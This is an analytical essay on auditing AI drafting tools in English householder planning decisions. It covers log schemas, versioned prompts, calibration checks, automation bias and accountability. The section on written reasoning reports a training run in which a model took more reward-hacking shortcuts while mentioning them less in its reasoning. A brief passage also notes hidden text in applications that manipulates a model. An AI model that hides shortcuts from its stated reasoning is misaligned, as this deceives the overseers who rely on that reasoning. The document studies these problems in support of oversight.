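Even accurate logs are hard to use if every supplier keeps them in a different format. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format, with open-source code, designed by staff at Westminster City Council's AI Innovation Lab. GRAIDES is a set of linked database tables. Some hold conversations, their messages and any attached files. Others hold the models, their settings and the prompt templates, and the rest hold assessments of the output by people or other models.

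The design is most useful to an auditor because it stores a user's original text separately from the full prompt, which includes the passages the software retrieved. Each message links to its template and settings, so one query could list every draft produced with version 14 of the instructions. The design covers the first five fields of the householder record, but not the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. It has no dedicated table for the officer's edits, the sign-off or the notice, so a planning department would have to add tables or use the general-purpose fields. It also has no hash chain.

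Knights and colleagues tried the approach on several of Westminster's tools, none of which handled planning cases. One was an assistant that answers staff questions about personnel policy. An expert wrote 121 test questions for it and approved 107 of its answers, or 88%, which exceeded the council's threshold of 80%. However, the expert approved only 71% of the answers about professional development.

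One study of a public website assistant tested whether a model could take over the grading of its conversations. Two people and a small OpenAI model graded the same 118 conversations on seven measures, from relevance to safety. The model's grades were close to the people's on six measures but noticeably harsher on conciseness. The team let the model grade all 865 conversations alone only after this comparison. Councils could follow the same order, because a model's grades for thousands of planning drafts are of little use until somebody has compared its grading with an experienced officer's.

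Another test used eight models to label 721 survey responses, deciding whether each of 23 themes was present. Six models exceeded 80% accuracy, but most themes are absent from most responses, so a model can be accurate by marking nearly every theme absent. GPT-4o-mini, which the team judged the best compromise between performance and cost, got 86.5% of the labels right but had an F1 score of only 38% on themes that were present.

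The trials show that a council can use such a database to compare tools and to recognise when a score is misleading. An audit trail has to let an outsider reconstruct a disputed decision from the records, but the trials did not test this.

### Instructions with version numbers

A vendor can change a tool's prompts, the instructions given to the model, in seconds. Mushkani argues that public bodies should govern prompts as a commons, a shared resource that its users help to manage. Otherwise the provider controls the model, the vendor controls the prompts, and the public body receives the output with no audit trail.

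The shared store would record each prompt's author group, area, version history and the value it is meant to promote. The store could run in one of three ways. In an open store, anyone with an account could propose a prompt, and moderators would remove only spam and unsafe material. A curated store would require a maintainer's review and a minimum spread of contributors. In a veto-enabled store, designated community organisations could also block a prompt during a time-limited review.

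For Mushkani's pilot, community groups and urban practitioners in a large North American city wrote 443 prompts, which software expanded to 3,317. Twelve people from six groups, including seniors and disabled people, then rated how acceptable the model's answers were to their own group, on a scale of one to seven. The average was 4.35 with a single author's prompt, 4.92 with the curated collection and 5.48 with the veto. Two raters are too few to represent a group such as the city's seniors, so the direction of the differences is more informative than the exact scores. Mushkani also reports that harmful outputs took 30.5 hours to fix in the open store and 5.6 with the veto, but the incidents were invented and the times depend on assumptions about the workflow. Mushkani predicts that versioned prompts will make outputs easier to trace and leaves this for others to test.

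Publishing a tool's instructions could help people game it, because a planning agent who knew the wording could write a design statement to match. This matters less in planning than in fraud detection, because agents already write statements to match planning policies, which are public so that people can follow them. Hidden text in an application that manipulates the model is a more serious risk. Mushkani proposes publishing each prompt's origin and history while restricting the full text, where necessary, to authorised reviewers.

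The case for recording version numbers for the tool's instructions is much stronger than the case for giving the community a veto over them. An auditor can't reconstruct a draft without the exact instructions, whoever wrote them. But a group with a veto might change how the local plan works without the public consultation and independent examination that take place before a council adopts it. Residents could comment on the instructions, with the council keeping the final say.

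### Answers that come with their code

A program can calculate the answers to some planning questions, such as whether a house lies inside a conservation area, and the software can record the calculation itself. *OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the city of Zurich's open data. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and a model searches descriptions of the available datasets. If none fits, the system tells the user and stops. Otherwise, a model writes a short Python program, runs it in a restricted environment, corrects any errors and returns a text answer, map or chart. The user can open the search terms, the datasets and the code.

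The researchers tested 11 models on 199 questions, with 430 datasets to search. The data could not answer 30 of the questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 98.2% of the answerable questions correctly. But the researchers tested the two stages separately and gave the model the right datasets before it wrote its code, so the rate for the whole process could be lower. Every question also had a single clear answer, unlike "Is this extension too big?" The open models they tested, which a city could run on its own computers, scored only 61% to 69%, though these models date from 2025 or earlier.

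In one of its mistakes, the system consistently gave a slightly wrong percentage of public parking spaces for disabled drivers because two datasets overlapped. For example, if a city has 50,000 public spaces, including 1,000 for disabled drivers that appear in both datasets, code that adds the two totals would divide 1,000 by 51,000 and get 1.96% instead of 2%. That answer looks plausible, and repeating the question would produce it again, but a reader of the code can see the faulty addition.

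Code is better evidence than an explanation because it produced the number. An auditor can run it again on the same data and get the same result. But correct code will still give a wrong answer if the data is wrong, for example if someone drew the conservation area's boundary in the wrong place. An auditor also has to understand Python to check the code, and few planning officers do. Six experts from the city administration, who watched a four-minute video of the system, worried most that wrong answers would damage public trust.

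### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

No program can calculate whether an extension would spoil a neighbour's outlook, so the record of that judgement will contain prose. Many current models also write out working before they answer. PlanAssist's tender calls for the "chain of logic", but this working is also generated text and may not explain how the model reached its recommendation. The model may have recommended refusal because similar reports usually end that way, and then written a plausible argument about daylight.

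Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. When Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty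 caused the change.

This run shows that pressure on what a model writes can change the writing without improving the behaviour. A supplier could create similar pressure by accident if it trained a model to produce explanations that officers accept. The run was small, Google did not use it for any released model, and the tasks were not planning cases, so it doesn't show that a planning assistant hides its reasons.

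Other researchers have altered models' written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the written steps of maths problems and had 13 models finish them. Faulty arithmetic reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% but did much less harm to large ones. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also found reasoning models mostly robust to such changes. A large model may recover because it detects the error, which would be reassuring, or because the written steps had little influence on its answer. In either case, an auditor can't assume that the answer follows from the written steps. Some newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra can reason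 outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

A better check is to change the facts and run the case again. Suppose the draft recommends refusal because of the neighbour's side window. The auditor removes the window from the inputs and runs each version ten times. If refusals fall from nine in ten to two in ten, the window mattered. If they stay at nine in ten, the window wasn't necessary to the recommendation, although it might have been one of two sufficient reasons. The auditor can do this only if the council saved the inputs, instructions and settings, and the model still exists. The record should also include the model's written reasons, labelled as output, because the officer may have relied on them.

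### How to check a confidence score

A confidence score raises the same doubt. The software may prompt the model for a percentage, or calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated. Either way, the score is useful only if the tool is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in about 95% of the cases it scores at 95%.

To check this, a council could run the tool on 200 old applications, have experienced officers decide the right outcome without seeing the drafts, and group the cases by score. These results are invented:

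| Average score in the group | Cases | Tool was right | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 102 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 4 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | None |

The average gap, weighted by number of cases, is seven points: (120 × 10 + 50 × 4 + 30 × 0) / 200. Where the gap falls matters more here than the average. If the software escalates only the two lower-scoring groups, it will flag 24 of the tool's 42 mistakes, and the other 18 will reach the officer with a score of about 95%.

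The size of each group limits what the council can conclude. With 120 cases, the true success rate probably lies within six or seven points of 85%, so the tool is almost certainly overconfident. With 30 cases the margin is about 18 points, and the perfect match in the bottom row could easily be luck.

A well-calibrated tool can still miss every harmful extension. Councils grant 90% of householder applications, so a program that approved every one with 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. The council should check approvals and refusals separately, and see whether confidence scores tend to be lower in the cases the tool gets wrong. It should repeat these checks whenever the model, the instructions or the policy store changes.

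### Privacy, secrecy and logs that nobody reads

A complete record contains a lot of personal information. If the couple's form mentions a relative's disability, the software will have copied that into the prompt and perhaps into several drafts. A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data once the council no longer needs it.

An audit log can remain verifiable even if sensitive data is left out or erased. *Mandato* stores fingerprints of sensitive values in the log instead of the values themselves, so anyone who later produces the original can prove that it matches. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases old encrypted contents but keeps their fingerprints and records the erasure in a new entry, so the chain can still be verified. Anyone could identify a short answer by calculating the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches. Adding a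 secret random number to the answer before taking the fingerprint prevents this. After erasure, the auditor can no longer read or rerun the case.

The contents should therefore be kept for at least as long as a dispute could last. An appeal lodged at the 12-week deadline that takes the Planning Inspectorate's median of 18 weeks would end 30 weeks after the decision. The EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months, or about 26 weeks, which would run out before such an appeal ended. A sensible rule would be to keep everything until the time for appeals, court challenges and complaints has passed, and after that to keep only the versions, fingerprints, edits and sign-off.

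A model provider may refuse to share its internal logs to protect its own secrets, and some commercial services return only a summary of the model's working. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that such a company publish a signed reference to each relevant log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and hasn't been changed since, but couldn't see what it contains. That would be enough to settle a dispute about which model ran. To settle one about what the model received, the council would need its own copy of the input, which it should save before sending the input to the provider.

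Storing the records is cheap. If each case added five megabytes of text to the drawings that the council already keeps, a generous allowance even for several drafts, a year's householder decisions in England would add about 760 gigabytes. At three cents per gigabyte a month, storing that text would cost about $270 a year. Redacting records and answering requests to see them would cost far more in staff time.

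The most likely failure is that councils keep these records and nobody reads them. An average council decides nearly 500 householder applications a year. If 2% of the drafts missed the policy that should have decided the case, about ten drafts a year would be faulty. An auditor who read ten records at random would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finding no faulty drafts, and might reasonably report no problems. If a national body read ten records from each of 300 councils, it could expect to find about 60 faulty drafts, enough to see a pattern. Ojewale and colleagues note that the log can also record who inspects it, so a council could publish how many records anyone had opened.

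Some checks can be automated. If the policy store records when each plan stopped applying, a program can search every case for passages from plans that no longer applied when the tool wrote its draft. It would find every case in which the tool used the old four-metre limit, including those where nobody complained.

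## Does an officer's sign-off amount to real review?

A program that searches the log for out-of-date policies usually finds a faulty draft only after the council has issued its decision. The officer who signs the report is supposed to find the fault before then. In June 2026 MHCLG Digital promised residents that "a human planning officer will always be involved in the decision-making process". In the same announcement, the president of the Royal Institute of British Architects welcomed the experiment and spoke of maintaining "critical human oversight". PlanAssist's contract supports MHCLG Digital's promise by requiring a signature.

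According to these statements, the officer's presence is the safeguard. But it protects against errors only if officers notice when a draft is wrong, and research on how people use automated advice gives reason to doubt that they reliably do.

### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize the discretion of the person using it, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information for themselves.

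Green argues that the evidence is against relying on override powers, explanations or training to make human review effective. American judges were free to override risk scores, and often did so to detain people whose scores favoured release. Explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more, even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine.

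Bainbridge's problem is less severe in planning. Officers visit the site and know the street, so they have information the software lacks. Also, nobody has shown that PlanAssist judges extensions better than they do.

Green also argues that promising human review makes a poor tool look safe to adopt. Adding a reviewer doesn't solve the problem of an unreliable tool if the reviewer can't reliably catch its errors. He finds the promise circular as well. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing, then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score never changes a decision, there is no reason to use it. There is a similar tension between the ministry's claims that PlanAssist will make decisions more consistent and that the officer's judgement "will not change", because a tool can make decisions more consistent only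 by changing some of them.

### What the experiments found

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. But they show experts giving up correct answers on a task they perform every day.

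*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, each of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because these averages cover all six cases, if the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

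The evidence from public officials looks more reassuring. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers gave participants a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert. However, this comparison can't show whether officials defer too readily to both. The experiment with civil servants also took place shortly after a national scandal over the tax authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually wary.

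The amount of automation bias a study finds seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks from their own field, and three others that did so found much weaker bias. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Planning officers are experts doing their own job, so the danger is probably smaller than the worst figures from online workers suggest. But the radiologists were experts too, and nobody appears to have run such an experiment on planning officers.

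### A thousand applications

Suppose officers use an assistant on 1,000 householder applications, and its recommendation is wrong in 50 of them. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Who decides | Wrong drafts | Caught by officers | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with the tool, catching 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Officers with the tool, catching 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Officers working alone | None | Not applicable | 30 |

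The same software improves the council's decisions in the first row and worsens them in the second. The two methods perform equally well when officers catch 40% of the errors.

The table leaves out cases where an officer changes a correct draft and makes it wrong. If this happened in only 1% of the 950 sound cases, it would add about ten wrong decisions, and the advantage in the first row would disappear. Green's evidence on harmful overrides makes this a serious possibility.

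Researchers sometimes have to assume what share of errors reviewers catch because nobody has measured it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of American food benefits, assumes that staff spend five minutes on each AI flag and correct 80% of the real errors they review. That rate would be optimistic for planning officers, who have to work out whether a finished draft contains any errors without flags to show them where to look.

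Time affects some errors much more than others. The next table shows how one set of drafts could produce both catch rates.

| Where the error shows | Errors | Caught in an hour | Caught in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft itself, such as two paragraphs that contradict each other | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| In the policy or drawing, if the officer opens it | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Nowhere, unless the officer looks for what the draft left out | 15 | 3 | 0 |
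| Total | 50 | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) |

A manager who set a target of six reviews an hour would still see officers correcting drafts, but mostly for obvious faults, and policies the drafts had missed would go unnoticed. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

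A pre-written recommendation can lead an officer to catch fewer errors even when there is plenty of time. It gives the officer a conclusion to start from, as the suggested ratings did for the radiologists. It also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, because an officer who accepts the draft only has to sign it, while one who rejects it has to rewrite the assessment and record a reason. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A council could make the effort more equal by asking for a sentence of reasons in either case and by having the software supply a neutral report template for the officer who disagrees.

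### What makes a review effective

Reviewers need enough time, a practical way to change the outcome, and the authority to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A planning officer whose manager questions every override but never an acceptance will likewise learn not to override.

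Expertise helps, as the experienced radiologists showed, but it can fade. An officer who has written 300 reports on extensions knows what a draft should contain, but a recruit who has only edited drafts may not. New officers should therefore probably write some reports unaided. Managers need to understand the tools too. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior Australian public servants for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. The interviewees widely agreed that generative AI needs human oversight, but some doubted that senior colleagues who barely knew the tools could provide it.

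Access to the source documents may do more good than an explanation. EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations did more harm when simple explanations came with them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, designed an assistant for court staff in Los Angeles to address this problem. Their model first picks out quotations from the case file. Ordinary software then looks for each quotation in the original document and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the remaining quotations. A planning assistant could do the same with policies and drawings. This would make a misquotation much harder to miss, but it wouldn't reveal a policy that the search didn't retrieve.

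To catch that kind of omission, the officer could write down a view after the site visit and before opening the draft, such as "Probably refuse. Too close to the neighbour's kitchen window." If the draft then recommends approval and doesn't mention the window, the omission is obvious. Green considers this approach promising, but a later trial found less benefit than one might expect. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work on written cases, some seeing the AI's opinion first and others giving their own first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and the others 82%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources only. On the decisions that mattered most, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the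 AI's opinion first did better.

The trial is weak evidence against the idea in planning, because the AI's advice was mostly good and the researchers measured how much doctors gained from it, not which order protects people from bad advice. They also found that doctors' opinions can influence the AI's output, as well as the reverse. When doctors entered their own diagnoses first, all three reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the sampled cases, against 3% when the AI went first. If an officer types "probably refuse" into the assistant, its draft may simply repeat that view. The software should therefore finish its draft without access to the officer's note, and hide the draft until the officer has written the note.

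None of this measures how many errors a council's officers catch. A supervisor could measure that by putting old applications with deliberately faulty drafts into the queue, much as the researchers in Pakistan did, and counting how many drafts the officers reject. Ten planted drafts a year in each of the 15 councils now testing PlanAssist would make 150, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about eight percentage points. Ten drafts would be far too few to judge an individual council, let alone an officer. Staff should know about the test, and the software must be unable to issue a real decision from a planted case.

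Blind second assessments can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Another officer assesses a random sample of applications without seeing the draft or the first officer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. Worledge and colleagues used three independent reviewers for each court file and took the majority view. Even with detailed guidelines and mostly factual questions, pairs of reviewers disagreed on up to 12% of files for some requirements. Planning officers would surely disagree more often about the effect on a neighbour's outlook, so one dissenting assessment shouldn't count as proof of an error.

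### What a low override rate means

Suppose officers override 3% of the tool's recommendations. This could describe either of two very different councils.

| Per 1,000 applications | A good tool with alert officers | A poor tool with passive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 150 |
| Share that officers catch | 75% | 20% |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 120 |

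The override rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that officers catch, plus the share overridden by mistake. None of these figures can be worked out from the override rate alone. Green notes that some guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing, but setting a minimum override rate would make things worse because officers could meet it by rejecting sound drafts.

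Planted errors would quickly distinguish the two councils, since officers in the first would catch about three-quarters of them and officers in the second about a fifth. Blind assessments would show how many wrong decisions got through. The log can provide some evidence with less work. Attentive officers are likely to override the tool more often when it reports low confidence or when repeated runs disagree. If officers sign most reports without opening a drawing, the low override rate is probably a sign of weak review.

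Another test is whether officers respond to the quality of the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with help from AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't, and they were just as likely to follow either. A council could run a similar test on old cases by giving officers drafts from the current version of its tool and from a deliberately weakened one. If the override rate stayed at 3% for both, it wouldn't indicate how good the tool is.

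### Loosening review in stages

An agency that comes to trust a tool may want to check it less. For example, it might have a person approve every output for the first 100 cases, review the next few hundred only after they take effect, and then check an occasional sample.

The stages of England's PlanAssist rollout differ in how many councils use it, and an officer must sign every decision at every stage. The goal of near-instant processing will still create pressure to shorten each review.

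The total number of cases is a poor basis for deciding when to relax checks on a planning tool. Among 100 typical householder applications, only about ten deserve refusal. A tool that missed one in ten of those would still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of catching all ten. Over 30 such applications, the chance falls to about 4%. The council should therefore count refusals, which means waiting for roughly 300 applications before it relaxes its checks. Reviewing decisions afterwards is also risky, because the applicants may already have started building.

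A council could still require an officer to sign every decision but vary how much of each case the officer reworks. At first, officers would assess every application from scratch and then compare their view with the draft. If they continued to catch a high share of the errors planted to test them, they might stop rechecking measurements that a coded rule had already checked, but still judge the effect on neighbours themselves. Officers should return to full assessment whenever the council adopts a new model or rewrites the model's instructions.

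Reviewers can't safely skip the checks a tool usually gets right, because they don't know in advance which results in a new application need their attention. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), a model checked about 7,000 fields in 200 applications, and 76% of its checks needed no human intervention because they were either correct or obviously wrong. But the evaluators knew this only after examining the results.

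### Software that acts as well as drafts

An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps using other software, would give the officer much more to check than a single draft. It might detect a missing drawing, email the couple's architect, update the case file, select which specialist bodies to consult and write the report. Some of these steps would affect other people before the officer saw the draft.

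If an AI agent took 12 steps on each application and got each step right 99% of the time, about 11% of applications would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹²). A council with 500 householder cases a year would have 6,000 steps to oversee, and spending even a minute on each would take 100 hours.

According to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), public bodies are not organised for real review. The study drew on interviews with six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Specialist units, such as those for data protection and cybersecurity, could veto a project, but they became involved only when something triggered a review, such as a new project or a new type of data. They did not generally monitor projects after approving them. Some project teams saw these units as adversaries and cut back their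 plans before consulting them. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

One-off approval suits an agent less well than a building because an agent can change after it is approved. If PlanAssist switches to a reserve model on a busy afternoon, the approval given in the spring may no longer match the system in use. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central supervision. They want separate monitoring tools for technical teams and subject experts, and want non-technical staff to help design the screens they will use. They also warn that older computer systems may not record everything an agent does.

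However, the plan could fail because of the interviewees' main worry, which was workload. Staff were already busy and saw overseeing imperfect software as another burden. Six interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but it is easy to imagine in an English planning department. The least burdensome arrangement would be for an officer to approve any step that reaches someone outside the council or is hard to undo, such as a letter to a neighbour. The software would log the rest, and somebody would check a sample.

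### The case for imperfect review

The fair comparison for human review is with officers working alone, though critics can make it sound worthless by comparing it with a perfect reviewer. The Los Angeles court shows how bad unaided review can be when reviewers have too much to check. Each year debt collectors send the court as many as 30,000 requests for judgment, usually against people who never responded. Staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, another 10% asked for too much money and 32% needed correcting before judgment was granted.

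The researchers then gave court files to 66 law students, half of whom used the AI assistant. Students with the assistant judged 6.0% more requirements correctly and took 25.9% less time. They caught 17 of the 18 excessive claims in their files, while students working alone caught 11. They also caught nine of the 11 worst defects, compared with eight for the unaided students. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right, but the improvements outweighed those losses.

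This is good evidence that imperfect review can still be worth having. It supports using an assistant for the parts of planning that resemble the court's checklist, such as finding a date, a boundary or a policy. The researchers suggest that the gains are largest where checking an answer is quicker than finding it, which isn't the case when judging whether an extension would spoil a neighbour's outlook. An English officer also spends far longer than four minutes on a case, so the unaided standard to beat is probably higher.

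Green accepts that people and algorithms may do better together in some settings, but he wants the agency to prove this before using a tool. The agency would have to test the tool on volunteers and then on practitioners, publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, took the same position on the EU's AI Act, arguing that nobody should rely on human oversight if it fails to prevent harm in tests.

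For PlanAssist, the most convincing test would allocate live applications at random to officers with and without the tool, at their normal workload, and have a panel assess the outcomes blind. The ministry would need to report wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, along with the time taken. To reliably distinguish 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 from 20, each group would need about 3,800 applications. That is about 7,600 in total, more than the roughly 7,300 householder applications that the 15 councils in the trial together decide in a year.

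A smaller experiment could come first. Thirty officers might each assess 20 old applications, half of them refusals. They would have the tool's draft for ten applications and work without it on the other ten. Some of the drafts would be wrong. If officers did worse with the drafts, the ministry could remove the recommendation from the tool, keep the policy search and repeat the experiment.

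## Who answers for an error, and who can challenge it?

Officers will miss some faulty drafts however carefully the ministry tests the tool, and the people affected will want somebody to answer for the result. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A council that publishes a page about its use of AI has explained itself, but it isn't accountable for a particular refusal until a forum can question that refusal and act on the answer.

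### One wrong refusal

Suppose the council's old plan limited rear extensions to three metres and its new plan allows four, but nobody removed the old plan from the tool's policy store. The couple apply for 3.5 metres. The tool cites the old limit and recommends refusal, and the officer signs without opening the current plan.

The officer answers to a manager, who can ask about the unopened plan and start disciplinary action. An officer who belongs to the Royal Town Planning Institute also answers to the institute. The couple can't appeal against the officer personally, because the refusal is legally the council's decision. The officer also couldn't explain why the old plan was still in the store.

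The council answers for the refusal and can't excuse it by blaming the software, because the council has the duty to apply the adopted plan. A planning inspector can overturn the refusal and, if the council behaved unreasonably, make it pay the couple's appeal costs. Those costs don't cover months of delay or a builder's higher price.

The ministry answers to Parliament for choosing the tool, testing it and offering it to councils. The couple could ask their MP to raise the case or refer it to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates government departments. But the ministry could reply that it has never refused an extension itself.

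Google Cloud and its partners answer to the ministry under the contract. If the council never reported its new plan, the companies may have done nothing wrong. If the software kept using a plan that the council had withdrawn, the ministry could demand that they fix it. The couple have no contract with the companies, and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

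Software providers carry no legal liability for inaccurate AI output, according to a 2024 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects cited in an article published by RICS, the surveyors' professional body. That claim is too broad, because a contract can make a supplier liable to its customer, but it describes the couple's position fairly well.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes the officer as "in full control as the final decision-maker". Such arrangements risk creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails although they controlled little of it. The officer here did have some control, since they could have opened the current plan in two minutes. But the same mistake could recur in every rear extension case at that council, and disciplining one officer would not remove the old plan from the store.

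### Who can check the council

The bodies that might question the refusal have very different powers.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | What it has done about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning Inspectorate | The appeal papers and the site | Permission for the extension, and sometimes costs | Asked parties to declare substantial use of AI |
| Courts | The documents that the parties disclose | That the council take an unlawful decision again | Penalised lawyers who cited invented cases |
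| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | The council's files and staff | Nothing binding; it recommends remedies | Launched an AI assistant for complainants |
| National Audit Office | Government departments' records | Nothing; it reports to Parliament | Surveyed government bodies on their use of AI in 2023 and reported in 2024 |
| Elected committees | Papers and witnesses they call for | Nothing binding on a single planning case | Reported on AI in government in 2025 |
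| Professional bodies | Evidence about a member's conduct | Reprimand, suspension or expulsion | Issued advice and standards on using AI |

The Inspectorate is the most useful of these to the couple because an inspector decides the application afresh. If the couple quote the current plan, the inspector will apply the four-metre limit, whatever the council's software did.

The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires anyone who intentionally uses AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, to summarise or analyse, or to create or alter images to say so, state what they checked, and accept responsibility for the content. Spellchecker use doesn't need to be declared. In a large case, each expert who used AI must make a separate declaration. Councils must disclose their own use and send the original documents with any AI summary, because a summary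 might leave out a material consideration that was in the original letter. Improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an award of costs.

These rules depend on honesty, and there is little evidence of how well they work. The Planning Inspectorate issued them in September 2024. A few weeks later, someone asked how many uses of AI people had flagged in one type of application that year. The Inspectorate replied in *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications* that it had recorded none. The request mostly covered months before the guidance existed, so this reveals almost nothing about how many people used AI.

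The Inspectorate also has ties to the tool. It is an executive agency of the housing ministry, and MHCLG Digital names it among the experts helping to make sure PlanAssist handles policy, precedent and constraints correctly. Inspectors know which mistakes lead to successful appeals, so their help should improve the software. But an appellant who blames the software for a refusal might reasonably wonder whether an Inspectorate that advises on it will be sceptical enough. The Inspectorate could keep the staff who advise on the tool away from appeals that involve it, and publish that rule.

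Appeal bodies use AI themselves. UKAuthority's *Planning Inspectorate explores use of AI* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the Inspectorate had investigated AI for redacting documents and begun internal tests of Microsoft's Copilot. The Inspectorate's Scottish counterpart has told the public more, through the Scottish Government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals* policy statement, which sets out how its staff may use AI in casework.

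The couple would have to appeal before going to court, so the courts can rarely help them. A neighbour who objects to an approval has no right of appeal and can only go to court, usually within six weeks, or complain to the Ombudsman. A judge can quash the permission if the officer ignored the adopted plan, but not because the extension is poorly designed.

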